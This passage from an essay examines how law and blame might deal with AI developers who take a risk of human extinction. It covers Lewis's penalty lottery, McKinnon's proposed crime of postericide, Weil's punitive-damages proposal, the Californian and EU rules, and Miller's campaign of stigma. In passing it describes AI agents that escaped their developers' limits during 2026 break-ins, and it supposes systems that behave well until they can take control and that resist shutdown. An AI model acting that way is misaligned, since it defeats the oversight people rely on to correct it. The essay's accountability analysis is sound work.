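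Lewis then imagines a court that punishes a risk with an equal risk. A man who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying must draw from ten straws, eight of which mean death. Lewis changes this lottery in steps. The court could hold the draw before the trial, and give the winners a short prison sentence so that everyone takes the trial seriously. It could replace the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime, in which the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies. Finally, it could use the crime itself as the lottery, so that the criminal loses if the real victim dies. Courts already treat murder and attempted murder this way, though nobody calls it a lottery.

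Seen this way, the law treats Dee and Dum equally by exposing them to the same chance of a severe punishment. Nobody has to calculate the risk, because the risk to the criminal automatically matches the risk to the victim, whether "risk" means the objective chance or the criminal's own credence.

Lewis is not convinced that this is just. In a debate he imagines, an objector says that equally guilty people deserve to suffer equally. A defender of the lottery replies that courts do not lengthen a cheerful man's sentence to make him suffer as much as a gloomy one, and that people accept lotteries as a fair way to hand out other burdens. Lewis thinks the defender is winning the argument but suspects that the objector is right.

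Even if the lottery is fair for murder, it does not work for human extinction. Suppose the law gives two years in prison to someone whose gamble ends safely and 30 years to someone whose gamble ends in disaster. Riskier gambles should then get longer sentences on average, but if the disaster is extinction, no court will be left to impose the 30 years.

| Chance of disaster | Average sentence for an ordinary disaster | Average sentence if the disaster is extinction |
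|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8 years | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 years |
| 50% | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 years | 0.5 × 2 = 1 year |
| 80% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 2 = 24.4 years | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 years |

The more likely someone is to end humanity, the less punishment he can expect, because no one would be left to punish him if he did. He would die too, but he has already decided to take that chance. To deter people from risking extinction, the law has to punish them for taking the risk even when everyone survives.

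### The crime of postericide

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime, postericide, that could be punished even if the catastrophe did not happen. She defines it as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She expects that only groups such as states and multinational companies could commit it, and that they would do so systematically.

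Humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is at work, meaning a process that would quickly deplete the population or kill everyone if it continued. A small population alone is not enough, since early humans numbered only a few thousand for a long time without being about to die out. Someone commits postericide by creating an extinction mechanism or making an existing one worse.

The crime McKinnon describes does not require anyone to die. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where the prosecution has to show only that the driver's blood alcohol was over the limit, not that this particular driver was likely to hit anyone, because driving in that condition is a dangerous type of act. Similarly, a court would ask whether the defendant's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism.

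Her case rests on human security, which includes people's confidence that they will still be safe in the future. Mechanisms that could wipe out humanity destroy that security for the living and for those born later. Her case does not rely on the claim that extinction would be bad in itself.

An international court may not be the right place for such a case. The philosopher Larry May thinks crimes against humanity must target people as members of a group, such as a religion or an ethnic minority. Someone who endangers everybody does not single out any group, so May's definition would not cover them. McKinnon thinks this is a weakness in his theory, and it would certainly be odd if international law excluded an act because it endangered everyone. She prefers theories on which international courts protect basic rights from widespread violation, or hold people accountable to the whole human community.

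### Could it reach Owen?

Good intentions alone would not protect Owen, because postericide can be committed recklessly. But McKinnon describes a reckless person as someone who imposes a danger while conscious that it is impermissible. If Owen sincerely believes that the cures justify the risk, he does not fit that description. Her definition would therefore acquit researchers who had convinced themselves that the risk was justified, just as volitionists would excuse them. Under the more usual test, Owen only has to know about the risk, and the court decides whether it was justifiable.

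The size of the risk is another obstacle. McKinnon adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's three conditions under which people should act against a danger without waiting for a precise probability. First, the possible loss must be massive. Second, it must be significantly likely, judging by a well-understood mechanism and a build-up of the conditions for it. Third, preventing it must not cost too much.

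The AI case clearly meets the first condition, but the second is doubtful. McKinnon herself lists AI among the dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory than for global warming or nuclear winter. The agents behind the break-ins of July 2026 could attack a company but were far from able to replace humanity, though someone could argue that the break-ins revealed part of the mechanism.

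Under Shue's condition, the less anyone understands how Owen's system might kill people, the harder it is to convict him. Yet running a powerful system that nobody understands seems more reckless than running one that people do understand. The condition makes sense as protection against prosecutions based on speculation, but it works badly for a danger that may be poorly understood until it is too late.

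Legislators could avoid arguments in court about the probability by copying the drunk-driving rule more closely. They might make it a crime to train a system above a certain size without passing an independent safety review, so that a court would only have to decide whether the company had broken the rule. Legislators can use records of past crashes to choose an alcohol limit, but they have no such records for humanity's replacement by AI. They would have to set the size limit by judgment, and sceptics could reasonably complain that the law punished people for a danger nobody had demonstrated.

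Postericide would also leave out replacement that doesn't threaten extinction. McKinnon imagines a benign AI that keeps a small human population reproducing safely, and says those people would not be near extinction. If AI systems took permanent control of humanity's future but kept everyone healthy, nothing would be driving humanity to extinction either. A world government of machines might be terrible for human security, but punishing someone for creating one would require a separate crime.

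International courts try only individuals, so a prosecutor would have to choose whom to charge. McKinnon says this requires principles linking individuals to their group's actions, and leaves those principles for later work. The chief executive who approves a dangerous training run is an obvious candidate, as are directors who knew the risk and could have stopped the run. Charging Iris, whose work was one contribution among a thousand, would be much harder to justify, and charging the receptionist would be absurd. A rule requiring both knowledge of the danger and real power over the decision would separate these cases fairly well, but it might encourage executives not to ask for test results.

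McKinnon acknowledges that the law might make extinction more likely if rich and powerful people hid what they were doing to avoid prosecution. It would also be unfair to convict Owen under a law passed after his project ended.

A different proposal would create an international crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, to prepare for a future in which new technology lets small groups or even individuals end humanity. The intent requirement makes the crime easier to defend, because almost nobody thinks people should be free to try to kill everyone. But it excludes Ruth and Owen, who both hope that AI does not replace humanity. The crime could cover a developer who built AI to wipe people out and make room for better successors. Adding a lesser offence for people who knowingly run a high risk, similar to manslaughter as a lesser offence than murder, would bring omnicide close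 to postericide and raise the same problems.

### Paying for the disaster that nearly happened

Lawsuits can address dangerous conduct without convicting anyone of a crime. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that a company could never pay for the worst harms its AI might cause. He distinguishes insurable risks from uninsurable ones, which could lead to catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. In a commentary for LawAI, a research institute on AI law, he explains that the threat of ordinary damages gives companies a reason to guard against insurable risks but not uninsurable ones.

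Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, he discusses letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic".

As a simplified example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a company's system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, so the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose the system also has a one-in-20 chance of causing a smaller accident closely connected to that danger. To make the company bear the expected loss, the court would have to add $2 billion to the damages for the accident, because one twentieth of $2 billion is $100 million.

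If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, as in Owen's case, the expected loss would be $10 trillion and the court would have to add $200 trillion. No company or insurer could pay that, and the company would go bankrupt, much as it would after the catastrophe itself. The proposal can therefore discourage fairly small risks of a catastrophe, but it cannot charge a company in full for a risk like Owen's.

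The proposal also requires an accident that someone can sue over. In a blog post for LawAI, Weil admits that liability works poorly for an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce a warning shot, meaning a smaller disaster that reveals the danger. A system that behaved well until it could take control would never give anyone grounds to sue. The break-ins are closer to the kind of accident his proposal needs, since companies can put a price on the damage and the agents had escaped the limits their developers set.

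Companies might also learn to prevent the warnings without making the catastrophe less likely. For example, a developer could stop its agents from attacking ordinary websites but leave them just as inclined to resist being shut down. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil therefore wants the size of the punitive damages to depend heavily on how far preventing that type of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that AI researchers disagree about. Using punitive damages in this way would also be new, and a company might argue that it violated the constitutional right to due process.

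Weil would also apply strict liability, so people harmed by AI would not have to prove negligence. This is an advantage over criminal law, because a court would not have to decide whether Owen was a reckless person. Owen's company would pay for the danger it created, whatever he believed.

### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

Some AI laws already penalise companies even when no harm has occurred. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A company that breaks its own plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European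 Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million under the European law and $1 million per violation under the Californian one. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. A company could publish its plan, follow it carefully and report every incident while its own researchers put the risk at 10%. The laws mostly require companies to take care and be open about the danger. They don't settle whether taking the risk was justified, which is harder to check.

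### Calling people evil

People can also penalise AI researchers without going to court. In 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller urged those who fear AI to stigmatise everyone who leads, funds, defends or works in the industry trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. He thinks critics should have the courage to call these people evil and treat them as traitors to their species. After they had suffered shame and ostracism, he would accept them back if they blew the whistle on their employers and joined the campaign against the technology.

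Part of his argument is that the public will not believe in an extinction risk if those who warn about it stay friendly with those who create it, because a parent who believed that someone was threatening his children would denounce that person. Many people may react this way. But a parent might also speak calmly to a man holding a gun, and nobody would take his calm as a sign that he doubted the danger.

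Some critics share Miller's fears but think he condemns the wrong thing. One replied that people should call the work evil without calling everyone who does it evil, because calling someone evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Miller answers that safety advocates have talked politely with developers for a decade, while AI's power has grown faster than its safety. His answer gives a reason to try something else but doesn't show that insults will work.

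Others object that Miller is unfair to people who do not share his beliefs. A capability researcher at Anthropic replied that he does his job because he thinks it reduces the risk on balance, though he sees about a 25% chance that this is a horrible mistake. He argued that it takes a smaller moral failing to work at an AI company than at a tobacco company. Miller replied that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion.

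Comparing death tolls does not settle the argument about character, because tobacco executives know that their product kills people and many AI researchers sincerely expect theirs not to. Miller's better point is that people in the industry have already heard the warnings, some from their own chief executives. That makes it fair to ask whether they have taken the warnings seriously, but the answer will differ from person to person. The Anthropic researcher accepted that many of his peers might be guilty of something like negligence or wilful ignorance.

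Miller's call also covers safety staff, whose work he dismisses as a performance that makes the companies look good. If stigma drives out mainly the people who worry about the danger, it could make companies less careful. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees are worried. If half of them leave and their replacements are not worried, the worried share falls from 20% to 10%. Those who stay may also stop talking to critics. An alignment researcher at OpenAI said that Nazi comparisons in the discussion of Miller's proposal made him less willing to engage with the people making them.

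Stigma might also help. If talented graduates became ashamed to join AI companies, those companies would find it harder to hire, and existing staff might ask for more safeguards. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. It probably depends on how easily a company can replace the people it loses, and on whether those who leave speak out, as Coxon did, or say nothing.

### Deserved blame and useful blame

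Much of this dispute comes from confusing whether Owen deserves blame with whether other people should express it. The first depends on what he did and what he knew at the time, while the second depends partly on what would happen if they expressed it. Shaming an innocent recruit might frighten others away from the industry, but she would not deserve it. A researcher might fully deserve public condemnation even if its only effect would be to persuade his colleagues to hide their doubts.

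Jensen's case for leniency towards lucky risk-takers belongs to the second question, because he accepts that they are as culpable as unlucky ones. His worry that blaming everyone who takes risks would demand too much is a weak reason for leniency towards Owen, but it is a serious objection to condemning whole industries. Chip makers, cloud providers and paying customers all help AI companies to grow, and most of them don't decide how dangerous the next model will be. If we condemn everyone who contributes anything as evil, the condemnation gives no one a reason to behave better than the rest.

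A fair practice would blame people no more than they deserve, and would do so publicly only if the likely effects justified it. It would focus on conduct that outsiders can identify and people can stop, such as hiding test results, punishing colleagues who object or breaking a promise to pause. It would also be more lenient with researchers who publish their risk estimates than with those who conceal them.
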